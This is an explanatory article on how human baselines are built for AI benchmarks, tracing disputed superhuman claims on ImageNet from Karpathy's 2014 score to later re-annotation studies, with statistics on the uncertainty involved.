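# Disputed claims of superhuman performance on ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and what they imply for claims about moral judgment

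## What a human baseline measures

Researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers, and often report a human score beside the models' scores. Between 2015 and 2021, models passed the human score on ImageNet, where the task is to name the object in a photograph, and on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of tasks that test understanding of written English. Critics have since objected that the human scores came from very few people, or from people with little preparation. The same objection is relevant to studies reporting that language models judge moral and social questions better than individual people, because those results also depend on whom the researchers tested and how they combined the answers.

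### Questions and gold labels

A benchmark usually has a training portion, from which a model may learn, and a test set, which the developers keep back for scoring. Each test question has a recorded answer, called its gold label, and a system's accuracy is the share of questions on which its answer matches that label. This procedure doesn't check the labels themselves, which usually come from people, who sometimes make mistakes. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found a reading question in SuperGLUE about what changes the motion of an object. Its gold labels mark "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect, so a careful reader who accepts both loses credit. Declerck and colleagues add that a model can sometimes reproduce a label like this from accidental patterns in its training data, which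 a person seeing the question for the first time cannot do.

Questions on some subjects probably have no single right answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, recruited 117 people online and collected their answers to 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, most of them about social life, humour or ethics. People matched the gold label 69.7% of the time on average, and 72% on the benchmark about morally permissible actions. Carelessness could explain some of the mismatch, but participants often reported high confidence in ratings that fell between the extremes, and on some questions they split into two confident groups. Ying and colleagues reject fixed labels for moral permissibility and would compare a model with the whole spread of human answers. If they are right, a human score of 72% on such a test measures agreement with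 whoever set the labels, and a model that scored 85% would only be agreeing with those people more often.

### How researchers make a human baseline

A human baseline is the score that a particular group of people got on a test under particular conditions. Researchers use it as the score for a model to beat. To make one, they have to decide whom to recruit, how much training to give, how many questions to ask and what to do when the answers differ. Anyone whose answers go into labels or baselines is called an annotator or rater. Many annotators are crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small paid tasks, usually with little training.

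Two versions of the reading test SQuAD show how much these decisions can differ. The answer to each SQuAD question is a stretch of text from a Wikipedia article. Declerck and colleagues recount that, for the first version, its makers collected at least three answers to each question, counted one as the human's and treated the rest as correct answers. They advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes. For the second version, they asked workers to spend a minute on each question, collected 4.8 answers on average, and used the most common one as the human answer. Both results are called "human performance", but the first measures one hurried person, whose ability Declerck and colleagues think it probably underestimates, while the second measures the combined answers of several people who had more time.

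Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often give them only a sample of the test set, while the model answers all of it. In one SuperGLUE task, the sample was 100 questions out of roughly three thousand. A random sample does not favour either side on average, but it makes the human score less precise.

### Which human

The meaning of "superhuman" varies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean accuracy above the human average. The standard in chess was higher, because IBM's Deep Blue had to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Declerck and colleagues contrast that match with the loosely estimated baselines used in language research.

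Human scores on the same test can vary widely depending on who takes it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of academic and professional subjects and gave two human scores. Crowdworkers without special knowledge got 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, not a result anyone achieved on the whole test. It combines 95th-percentile scores on real exams, such as the US medical licensing exam, with educated guesses for subjects that lacked such data. A model that scored 60% would be far above the crowdworkers and far below the expert estimate, so one could truthfully describe it as either above or below a human baseline.

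The top individual score is an awkward baseline because it depends partly on luck and on how many people were tested. Suppose five people are equally able and each would get 80% right in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, luck alone would raise the top score to nearly 85% on average, and a larger group would have a higher top score on average. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes placing a model within the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults, and distinguishes a model above the median from one at the 99th percentile. The paper describes beating the sample's maximum as a somewhat stronger test, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

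*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a current benchmark in which ten members of the public try each interactive puzzle environment. The developers rank those who complete a level by how few actions they needed, and the middle performer (third of five, say) sets the baseline. This keeps one exceptional run from setting the baseline. It also leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, so the middle performer is probably somewhat better than the median participant.

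Every comparison so far uses an individual standard, which measures the model against one person, whether average, best or expert. Under an aggregate standard, the model must beat the combined answer of many people, usually their majority vote.

### Five annotators and one model

Take a test of yes-or-no questions and five annotators, each right 80% of the time, whose mistakes are independent, so that an error by one of them on some question makes an error by the others no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, five ways to choose which four, and one way for all five to be right, so the probability of a correct majority is

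10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942.

The five get 94.2% by majority vote. A model that gets 90% therefore scores higher than any one of them but lower than their majority vote, though both comparisons use the same questions and the same recorded answers.

| Human score, from the same annotators | Accuracy | Model at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one annotator | 80% | ahead |
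| Majority vote of three | 89.6% | barely ahead |
| Majority vote of five | 94.2% | behind |
| At least one of the five is right | 99.97% | behind |

Figures like the one in the last row do appear in print. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) mentions two people who scored 97% and 98% on an earlier set of puzzles and "collectively" solved all of them, meaning that each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. This is good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, but it isn't a method for answering them, because someone would have to know which person to believe when the two differed.

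Voting helps only to the extent that the annotators make different mistakes. If all five get the same questions wrong, their majority vote scores 80%, the same as each of them. Partial overlap seems more likely in practice. Suppose all five miss the same one question in ten and make independent errors on the rest, with each person's overall accuracy still at 80%. The vote then scores 89.0%, so a model at 90% beats the group as well as each individual. Wrong gold labels produce this kind of overlap because they count against everyone who knows the right answer. Where each person is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

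Radiology offers a case similar to the five-annotator one. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to detect conditions on chest X-rays and tested it on studies from 500 patients, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the gold label. Three other radiologists read the same studies. On three of the five conditions (an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs), the model did better than each of the three radiologists but worse than their majority vote. The abstract mentions only the comparison with individual radiologists. The paper reports no significance test, so some of these margins may be due to chance. The gold label was also itself a vote, so a reader who spots something that most colleagues miss is marked wrong, while a panel's vote, which evens out individual habits, more easily matches the vote of another panel. The comparison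 therefore cannot show whether a reading scored higher because it was more accurate or because it was more typical.

### Sampling questions and sampling people

A human score is an estimate, and part of its uncertainty comes from the questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. What researchers want is the accuracy over the whole supply, and the standard error is the typical distance between that figure and the score on the sample. For a proportion p of right answers to n independent questions,

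standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score gives the usual 95% interval. A person who gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of four percentage points, so the interval runs from about 72% to 88%. For a model that gets 90 of 100 the standard error is three points. To find the standard error of the difference between two separate scores, Miller squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the root, which here gives five points. The model's ten-point lead thus comes with an interval from 0.2 to 19.8 points. When both have answered the same questions, a comparison question by question usually narrows this. Without that help, telling a one-point lead from luck at around 90% accuracy takes some 6,900 questions on each side.

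The formula can mislead when a baseline is small. It gives an annotator who answers all 100 questions correctly a standard error of zero, although someone whose true accuracy is 97% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. A position paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), advises against this method of calculation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula can also understate the error when questions come in groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one, because a reader who misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several of its questions.

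Answers from one person also come as a group, so the baseline depends on who was tested. Another annotator from the same pool might have scored 70%, or 92%. Researchers estimate this uncertainty from the differences between annotators. If three people score 76%, 80% and 84% on a long test, the standard deviation is four points, and their average, as an estimate for the whole pool, has a standard error of 4/√3, or about 2.3 points. Researchers can't calculate this from one person's score, because the standard deviation requires dividing by the number of people minus one, which is zero. Giving that person more questions doesn't help. Labelling 50,000 images would measure their own accuracy to within a fraction of a point, but the next person's accuracy would be as uncertain as before.

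Experimental psychologists have long had to deal with both problems together. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains that researchers who average away the differences between participants or between items risk conclusions that hold only for the participants or items they tested.

How much the choice of people matters depends on the task. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 22.1% of the variation in ratings, and differences between models accounted for 0.7%. Dropping one annotator could change which model won. With the study's 290 items, a conventional level of reliability would have required 27 annotators. Taste in emojis is presumably more personal than the naming of dog breeds, so this is close to an extreme case, but ratings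 of offensive language show a similar pattern. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters for a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis took account of each rater's behaviour across items.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) says researchers should report how many people they tested, how expert they were and how much their scores varied. It criticizes an image-classification study that claimed to exceed human performance based on a comparison with one annotator. The 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet, which models beat in 2015, was one person's score.

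## ImageNet, 2014 to 2015: one annotator's score and the models that passed it

The 5.1% came from Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford University. In 2014 he labelled 1,500 images from the ImageNet test set to compare his error rate with that of the year's best model, and his was lower. But within six months, Microsoft and Google researchers had each announced a model with a slightly lower error rate than his, and both groups wrote that they had surpassed human accuracy.

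### The test and its labels

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million images, sorted by what they show. Reported scores usually refer to a smaller test used in an annual competition that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how they built the test in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Since 2012 it has had the same 1,000 classes, which include "cowboy boot" and 120 breeds of dog. Competitors train their models on about 1.2 million labelled images and then submit guesses for another 100,000, whose labels the organisers keep secret.

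Each image has one gold label, and a model may make five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of images for which no guess matches the label. The extra guesses help because many images show several objects, but the label names only one of them.

The organisers made the labels by searching the web for pictures of each class and asking crowdworkers whether each picture showed that class. They kept the images that a convincing majority accepted. When they later checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

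Giving these labels was much easier than taking the test. A crowdworker who saw a picture of a terrier only had to say whether it was a "Border Terrier", with the definition on the screen, while a person taking the test has to find "Border Terrier" among 1,000 classes. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, gives this as the main reason people don't score 100% on a test that people labelled.

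### Finding someone to take it

When GoogLeNet, Google's entry, won the 2014 competition with a top-5 error of 6.7%, Karpathy became curious how a human would score. He shared an office with the organisers, so he was in a good position to find out. He built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of classes, with 13 example images for each class and related classes, such as motor vehicles, grouped together. The annotator could scroll through the list or search it, and then clicked on five classes.

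Finding annotators was harder. Karpathy and his colleagues considered hiring crowdworkers, then paying undergraduates, but even people in the lab who had worked with the dataset for some time struggled with the task. He organised a "labelling party" for them, and also tried using GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 classes to about 100. People still overlooked classes, and their error rates were as high as 13 to 15%. He eventually decided that the most efficient way to get close to GoogLeNet's accuracy was to practise and label the images himself.

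Karpathy practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, or some 25 hours in total. Many images took him only a moment, but identifying a breed of dog or a species of bird or monkey could take several minutes. He reports that he enjoyed only the first 200 or so. A second expert practised on 100 images and labelled 258. Russakovsky and colleagues report error rates of 5.1% for Karpathy (annotator A1) and 12.0% for the second expert (A2).

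The published results cover only the two people who persisted, and don't include figures for the colleagues who scored 13 to 15%. The better of the two, Karpathy, became the human baseline, and he mentions on his website that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet". Using his score was a reasonable way to test whether a trained person could still beat the best model, but nobody picked him as a typical person, or even as a typical expert.

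### Karpathy against GoogLeNet

Russakovsky and colleagues also scored GoogLeNet on Karpathy's 1,500 images, so it is possible to compare the two image by image.

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy right | 1,352 | 72 | 1,424 |
| Karpathy wrong | 46 | 30 | 76 |
| Total | 1,398 | 102 | 1,500 |

Karpathy made 76 errors (5.1%) and GoogLeNet made 102 (6.8%). According to the test that Russakovsky and colleagues used, Karpathy would have had a lead at least this large by chance about 2.2% of the time if the two were equally accurate. That test assumes the scores came from separate sets of images, but Karpathy and GoogLeNet classified the same ones. An image-by-image comparison uses only the 118 images that exactly one of them got right. Karpathy got 72 of these, compared with the 59 or so expected if they were equally accurate. A split at least this favourable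 to him would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the evidence that he beat GoogLeNet was somewhat stronger than the published figure suggests.

They missed 30 images in common, when about five would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Some images were evidently hard for anyone, and the five with wrong gold labels were nearly impossible to get right.

### What each side got wrong

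Otherwise, Karpathy and GoogLeNet tended to make different kinds of errors. About 28 of Karpathy's 76 errors were confusions between similar species or breeds, compared with about 7 of GoogLeNet's 102. He made about 18 more because he didn't remember that the right class was on the list, although the label seemed obvious once pointed out. In about four cases, the 13 examples misled him. If every example of a Kelpie has a black coat, an annotator may wrongly decide that a brown Kelpie is another breed.

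Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem or a quill in someone's hand, caused about 22 of GoogLeNet's errors and none of Karpathy's. Thirteen of the images GoogLeNet missed had photographic filters that changed their colours or contrast. It also missed about six abstract depictions, such as paintings, plush toys and statues, and Karpathy missed none of these. Images with several objects caused 24 of GoogLeNet's errors and 12 of Karpathy's.

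Roughly 50 of Karpathy's 76 errors came from not knowing the classes well enough, and few if any came from failing to see what was in the picture. His error rate would have been 3.9% if he had avoided only the 18 errors in which he forgot that a class existed. Russakovsky and colleagues expected that more practice would remove many of these errors, and that specialists in dogs or birds would make fewer of the others. GoogLeNet, which was trained on at least 732 images of every class, made far fewer errors of this kind.

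The comparison therefore depends on which classes the organisers chose. In 2012 they replaced 90 of the earlier classes with dog breeds to test fine distinctions. Karpathy's lead would probably have been wider on a test with fewer breeds and more sketches or filtered photographs, and might have been reversed on one with still more breeds.

### Two annotators together

Karpathy and the second annotator both labeled the same 204 images. Both were right on 174, only Karpathy on 19, only the second annotator on 6, and neither on 5. Russakovsky and colleagues use these figures to estimate the error of an "optimistic" human, who gets an image right whenever at least one of the two did. That error is 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9% on the same images.

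This score counts an image as correct if at least one annotator got it right, so neither annotator achieved it alone. It also allows the two people up to ten different guesses per image, while GoogLeNet had five. The separate scores are much less favourable to people. Karpathy alone missed 11 of the 204 images, one more than GoogLeNet. Still, when one annotator missed an image, the other usually got it right, so annotators who discussed their answers might well have done better than either did alone. Two of the five images that both annotators missed had wrong gold labels, which leaves only three that even a perfect way of combining their answers would have got wrong.

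### The claims of 2015

In February 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing announced a top-5 error of 4.94%. Their model was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal settings. One of their changes let the network learn how its units respond to negative inputs. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* that, to their knowledge, this was the first published result to surpass humans on the test.

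They disclosed that the human score came from a single well-trained annotator, who used a special interface with 13 examples per class and labelled a random sample of 1,500 images. They also warned against concluding that machines see better than people in general, since models still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects that people recognise easily. Their model missed 49% of the images labelled "letter opener" and 38% of those labelled "spotlight", though it made no errors in 113 other classes.

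Later that month, two Google researchers reported an error rate of 4.82%. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, had found that a network learns faster if it rescales the signals passing between its layers during training. Their abstract describes the result as "exceeding the accuracy of human raters". The plural is misleading because Russakovsky and colleagues had tested two raters, and GoogLeNet had already done far better than one of them, which left only Karpathy's score to exceed. The public version of Karpathy's labelling page also uses the plural, stating that "our best annotators" reach about 5.1%.

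Both record scores came from combining the outputs of six networks. Ioffe and Szegedy averaged the probabilities that their six networks gave to each class. On a separate set of 50,000 images, the best single network had an error of 5.71% in Microsoft's case and 5.82% in Google's, so neither group had a single network that beat 5.1%. It is reasonable to treat six networks as one system, because anyone with enough computing power can run them together, but the human score came from one person working alone. Russakovsky and colleagues had already suggested that combining several people's answers might lower the human error rate too.

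Much of the caution disappeared in the publicity. Eckel wrote in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, on Microsoft's blog, that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify the test's objects. He also repeated the researchers' warning, and one of them, Jian Sun, told him that computers still made mistakes telling sheep from cows, although they were better than people at telling breeds of sheep apart. VentureBeat's headline, *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans and Google*, included no such qualifications.

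In June the annotator himself disputed the claim of superhuman performance in a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. He was discussing *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears* (2015), an essay about a network that mistook a sofa for a big cat. He described the baseline as one labeller "with a fixed amount of training and a slightly-above average determination", and complained that the media had turned it into "AI now Super-Human". He wrote that nobody in the field really believed these networks saw better than people.

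By then the record had fallen again. In May *Deep Image* (2015), from the Chinese company Baidu, reported 4.58% and also gave 5.1% as human performance. In June ImageNet's organisers (2015) announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 sets of guesses in under six months. The rules allowed two a week, or fewer than 50 over that period. Each submission receives a score, so a team that submits often can keep the version that happens to suit the test images, and its best score will tend to overstate how well the model would do on new ones. This effect is probably small with 100,000 test images, but the leads in dispute were also small.

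### How much a lead of 0.16 points shows

The formula for the standard error of a proportion, applied to Karpathy's score, gives

√(0.0507 × 0.9493/1,500) ≈ 0.0057,

or 0.57 percentage points. The 95% interval around his 5.1% runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's lead over him was 0.16 points, less than a third of one standard error, so it is no evidence that the model was more accurate than Karpathy. Two more correct answers would have brought his error down to 4.93% and put him back in front of Microsoft. Four more would have put him in front of Google.

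Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the human score. The models classified 100,000 images, so the standard error of their scores is about 0.07 percentage points. Karpathy would have had to label 6,000 images to halve his standard error, which would have taken about 100 hours at his usual pace.

Karpathy's sample may also have been slightly harder than the full test. GoogLeNet's error was 6.8% on his 1,500 images and 6.66% on all 100,000. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is nearly as large as Microsoft's lead. The organisers could have dealt with this by scoring the new models on his images, as they had done with GoogLeNet. The Microsoft researchers could not do this themselves because they didn't have the test labels.

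In December 2015 the same Microsoft team won that year's competition with networks of up to 152 layers, several times deeper than earlier ones. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) gives a top-5 error of 3.57% for six of these networks combined. The table compares the successive records with the range for Karpathy. Most of the single-network scores come from the separate set of 50,000 images.

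| Entry | Combined networks | Best single network | Combined score against Karpathy's 4.0 to 6.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 6.66% | 7.89% | worse |
| He and colleagues, February 2015 | 4.94% | 5.71% | within the range |
| Ioffe and Szegedy, February 2015 | 4.82% | 5.82% | within the range |
| *Deep Image*, May 2015 | 4.58% | 5.40% | within the range |
| *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, December 2015 | 3.57% | 4.49% | better |

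The December error rate is about two and a half standard errors below Karpathy's, a difference that luck in the choice of images is unlikely to explain. The claim that a model had beaten him was premature in February but well supported by December. Microsoft's second announcement was more modest, describing accuracy that "meets and sometimes exceeds human-level performance", and its researchers added that computers were getting very good at very narrow tasks.

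### Which people the models had beaten

Karpathy's interval accounts only for the choice of images, and there is little evidence of how other people would have done. The second annotator's error was about 7 points higher than his, a gap more than forty times Microsoft's lead. On the 204 images they shared, Karpathy missed 11 and the second annotator missed 24, so easier images don't explain the gap. Practice must explain some of it, since Karpathy had seen five times as many practice images, but results from two people can't show how much. There was no better evidence of how trained people differ until 2020, when Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five of them in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They also measured multi-label accuracy, which counts a guess as right if it matches any label that reviewers judged correct.

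The wide variation also helps the claimants, because Karpathy was hard to beat. He had practised for hours, had the list of classes and the examples in front of him, and took several minutes over an image when he needed to. His colleagues, who knew the dataset, had made more than twice as many errors. Even allowing for the small sample, the second annotator's true error rate was probably between 8% and 16%, so every model in the table was better than that person. If "human-level" had meant an expert with an afternoon's practice, GoogLeNet would have reached it in 2014, and the dispute over a sixth of a percentage point would have been unnecessary.

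Models appear to have passed less experienced people even earlier. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) used Karpathy's labelling page to estimate an untrained person's accuracy. It estimated that models took three years to get from that level to a trained person's, which would mean they reached the untrained level around 2012.

Karpathy had drawn a similar conclusion in February 2015, in a note he added to his account after the first claims appeared. "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve," he wrote, meaning that people can lower their error rate with more effort and expertise. He put his own error rate at 5.1% and those of his less patient colleagues at up to 15%. After judging which of his own errors were avoidable, he estimated that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to about 3%, with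 2% as an optimistic limit, but he had not tested such a group. The December model's error rate, 3.57%, was still above his 3% estimate.

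## ImageNet measured again, 2020 to the present

Karpathy had guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might reduce the human error rate on ImageNet to about 3%. Shankar and colleagues formed a similar group in 2019. Five of them trained for about two months, labelled 2,000 images each, and did clearly better than the models of early 2015. Their scores can't be compared directly with Karpathy's 5.1%, because they considered top-5 error a poor measure and replaced it.

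### Counting every correct answer

The usual alternative to top-5 accuracy is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a single guess matches the gold label. It is too strict when a photograph shows several things. A picture with the gold label "desk" may also show a laptop, a screen and a coffee mug, and a model that answers "laptop" is marked wrong. In one example from Shankar and colleagues, a groom and a woman's gown fill the foreground, but the gold label is "picket fence", for the fence behind them.

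Top-5 error reduces this problem but is too lenient about classes that look alike. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a model that can recognise a turtle but can't distinguish between the five will always be marked correct if it lists them all.

Multi-label accuracy avoids both faults by allowing one guess and accepting any correct answer. To decide which answers were correct, Shankar and colleagues collected the top guesses of 72 models on about 40,000 images. Three of the researchers spent three months judging all 182,597 distinct guesses. They accepted labels for additional objects and for overlapping classes. (ImageNet has a class for African elephants and a class "tusker" for any animal with visible tusks, so an elephant can belong to both.) They also accepted labels that nobody could rule out, as when a photograph might show either a lakeshore or a seashore. About 18% of the original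 ImageNet images had more than one correct label. Multi-label accuracy was typically 8.9 percentage points higher than a model's top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy.

The new measure hardly changed the ranking of the models. It matters more for comparisons with people, because a model can learn which of several correct labels is likely to be the gold label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, traced the problem to how the organisers made the labels. Crowdworkers confirmed one proposed label without seeing the alternatives, so the web search that found a picture in effect determined its label. New annotators examined 10,000 images for the study and found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 of them. On 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was not the one named by the gold label. Models still predicted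 the gold label on such images far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) measured this advantage class by class, after asking five crowdworkers to judge the candidate labels for each disputed image. Pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Someone who chose at random among the correct labels would match the gold label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two of the leading models matched it 71% of the time. A person taking the test has had much less chance to learn which correct label ImageNet tends to use, so a top-1 comparison would favour the model for reasons that have little to do with recognising objects. The paper also found that when one of the best recent models disagreed with the gold label and the crowdworkers' answers supported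 only one of the two, they supported the model more often.

### Five annotators and 2,000 images

All five annotators were authors of the study. Shankar and colleagues explain that they could hardly persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and then label thousands of images.

The researchers designed the training around the errors Karpathy had made. They built exercises with immediate feedback on groups of similar species and breeds, such as terriers, monkeys and insects. To help annotators remember all the classes, they made a page where the list could be searched or explored as a diagram. They provided 100 example images per class, compared with Karpathy's 13. They practised on a set of 3,000 images and wrote a 400-page guide to telling classes apart, with detailed entries for 431 of them. A dog-show judge with 20 years' experience helped with the hardest breeds.

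The test had 2,000 images. Half came from the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers use because their labels are public. The other half came from ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that four of the same researchers had collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The annotators gave one answer per image, without knowing which set it came from. They typically took 26 seconds per image, though one took 40 minutes. The median annotator needed 36 hours for the whole test.

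People sometimes gave answers that no model had given. After the test, all five annotators decided together whether those answers were correct. They couldn't look up their own answers, and they mixed in random guesses from models to make it harder to tell whose answer they were judging.

| Multi-label accuracy | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Objects only, original | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
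| Annotator A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Annotator B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Annotator C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Annotator D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Annotator E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

All five annotators did better than the models of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points according to Shankar and colleagues. That would put those models at about 88 or 89%, below even the 95% interval for annotator A (90.0 to 93.5%). So when researchers first announced superhuman accuracy, models were behind all five on this measure. This doesn't show that they were behind Karpathy, who had much less training and whose answers nobody has rescored this way.

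By 2020 the comparison on the original images was close. Three of the five annotators beat the best model, which had trained on a billion Instagram images. The annotators averaged 95.2%, with a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the model's 95.5% is indistinguishable from the accuracy of the average trained annotator.

Annotator E beat the model by 18 images in 1,000. Shankar and colleagues compared the two image by image and found that a difference this large would arise by chance 3.7% of the time if they were equally accurate (p = 0.037). The p-value overstates the evidence, because E was the best of five people and the top score in a group tends to include some luck. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by five, giving about 0.19. This may be too severe, because the model was also the best of many. The abstract describes the latest models as "on par with our best human labeler",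 which seems fair for the original images.

People and models still had different weaknesses. On the 590 object classes, every annotator beat the best model, and on the original images the top annotator scored 99.1%, compared with the model's 95.0%. The ten images that all five annotators got wrong showed animals, nine of them dogs. Of the 27 images that all 72 models got wrong, 19 showed objects, among them a cup, a nail and a spotlight. "Spotlight" had also been one of the weakest classes for Microsoft's model in 2015. Without the dog classes, four of the five annotators would have beaten the best model instead of three, so the result depended partly on how many dogs the organisers had included, as it had in Karpathy's contest with GoogLeNet.

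### New photographs

The annotators and the models differed most on ImageNetV2. Every annotator scored within one point of their result on the original images, while the models scored 5 to 8 points lower. The best model made about 45 errors per thousand original images and 104 per thousand new ones, which was more than even annotator A made.

Earlier tests with top-1 accuracy had found larger drops, of 11 to 14 points. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute much of this to single-label scoring, because more of the new photographs show several objects. When they allowed each of 315 models as many guesses as an image had correct labels, the gap narrowed substantially. The results of Shankar and colleagues partly fit this explanation, since multi-label scoring cut the drop roughly in half. The remaining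 drop can't be explained by the new photographs being harder in general, because people found them no harder.

The original images therefore made the models of 2020 look better than they were at naming objects in new photographs. ImageNetV2, whose photographs were collected in nearly the same way, was a better measure of that ability, and on it the best of these models scored below all five people.

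### How far to trust the human scores

Testing five people is better than testing one, but these five came from a single research project, trained together and used the same guide. Their scores show what very motivated people can reach after months of practice, but are weak evidence of how anyone else would perform. Even among these five, error rates ranged from 2.7% to 8.1% on the original images.

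Annotators A, B and C may have had another advantage, because they had already seen all the test images and their labels when they judged the models' guesses. They then stayed away from the data for six months. Memory doesn't seem to have helped them much, since D and E, who had never seen the images, averaged 96.5% on the original set, compared with 94.3% for A, B and C. D and E each beat the best model on both sets.

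The worry about the answer key is harder to dismiss. The same people wrote the guide, took the test and then ruled on which answers were correct. Suppose annotator E believes a bowl with a narrow base counts as a "goblet". E will answer "goblet" in the test and will probably accept "goblet" in the review, even without remembering the earlier answer. This could raise all five people's scores more than the models' scores. Some evidence suggests the effect was small. After a panel at Google revised the labels, E's score on the original images moved only from 97.3% to 97.4%. However, the panel used the same guide, included a co-author of the 2020 study, and reviewed only images that models had got wrong.

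### Two models pass the best annotator

The Google panel was working on a defect in multi-label accuracy. The accepted labels come from answers that someone has already reviewed, so a new model's correct answer counts as an error if nobody has given it before. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent errors that a large model called ViT-3B made on about 20,000 of the original images.

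Some of the reviews required research beyond the image itself. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a car whose only sign of being a taxi was its yellow paint. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up taxis in that city and found the same car and style of licence plate. The question in the paper's title comes from a picture of unbaked bagels with the gold label "dough", which a model had called "bagel". The panel decided that 298 of the 676 answers (44%) were correct or unclear, or that the original label was wrong. ViT-3B's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

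Vasudevan and colleagues then used the revised labels to compare ViT-3B and a second model, Greedy Soups, with annotator E on the 1,000 original images that E had labelled.

| Multi-label accuracy, revised labels | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Annotator E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

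ViT-3B and Greedy Soups both beat the best annotator, E, overall. E made about 26 errors, ViT-3B 22 and Greedy Soups 14. ViT-3B's four-image lead could easily be chance. Greedy Soups' 12-image lead is about 1.9 standard errors by the formula for two separate scores, so it is probably real, and an image-by-image test might well strengthen the evidence. E kept a slight lead on objects, but its lead over Greedy Soups there was only about one image in 590, effectively a tie.

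The review procedure may have helped the models slightly. The panel reconsidered images that ViT-3B or Greedy Soups had got wrong, so these models stood to gain whenever it overturned an earlier ruling. E's wrong answers were reconsidered only if they were on the same images. But most of this re-examination only gave the models' new answers the kind of review that E's answers had already received in 2020.

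A model with a high average can still make strange errors. The panel classed 155 of ViT-3B's remaining 378 errors, about 40%, as major, meaning that anyone who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model labeled pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Major errors occurred on fewer than one image in a hundred, but annotator E would presumably not have made them.

On the better measure, models trailed all five annotators in early 2015, matched the average one in 2020, and passed the best one in 2022. The 2015 claim was premature by several years. The later result also met a stricter standard, because the models beat the best of five people who had trained for months, and did so with one guess per image instead of five. This result covers only the original photographs. Vasudevan and colleagues didn't compare the new models with people on ImageNetV2, where the human lead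 had been widest, but models have improved so much since then that this lead has probably gone too.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

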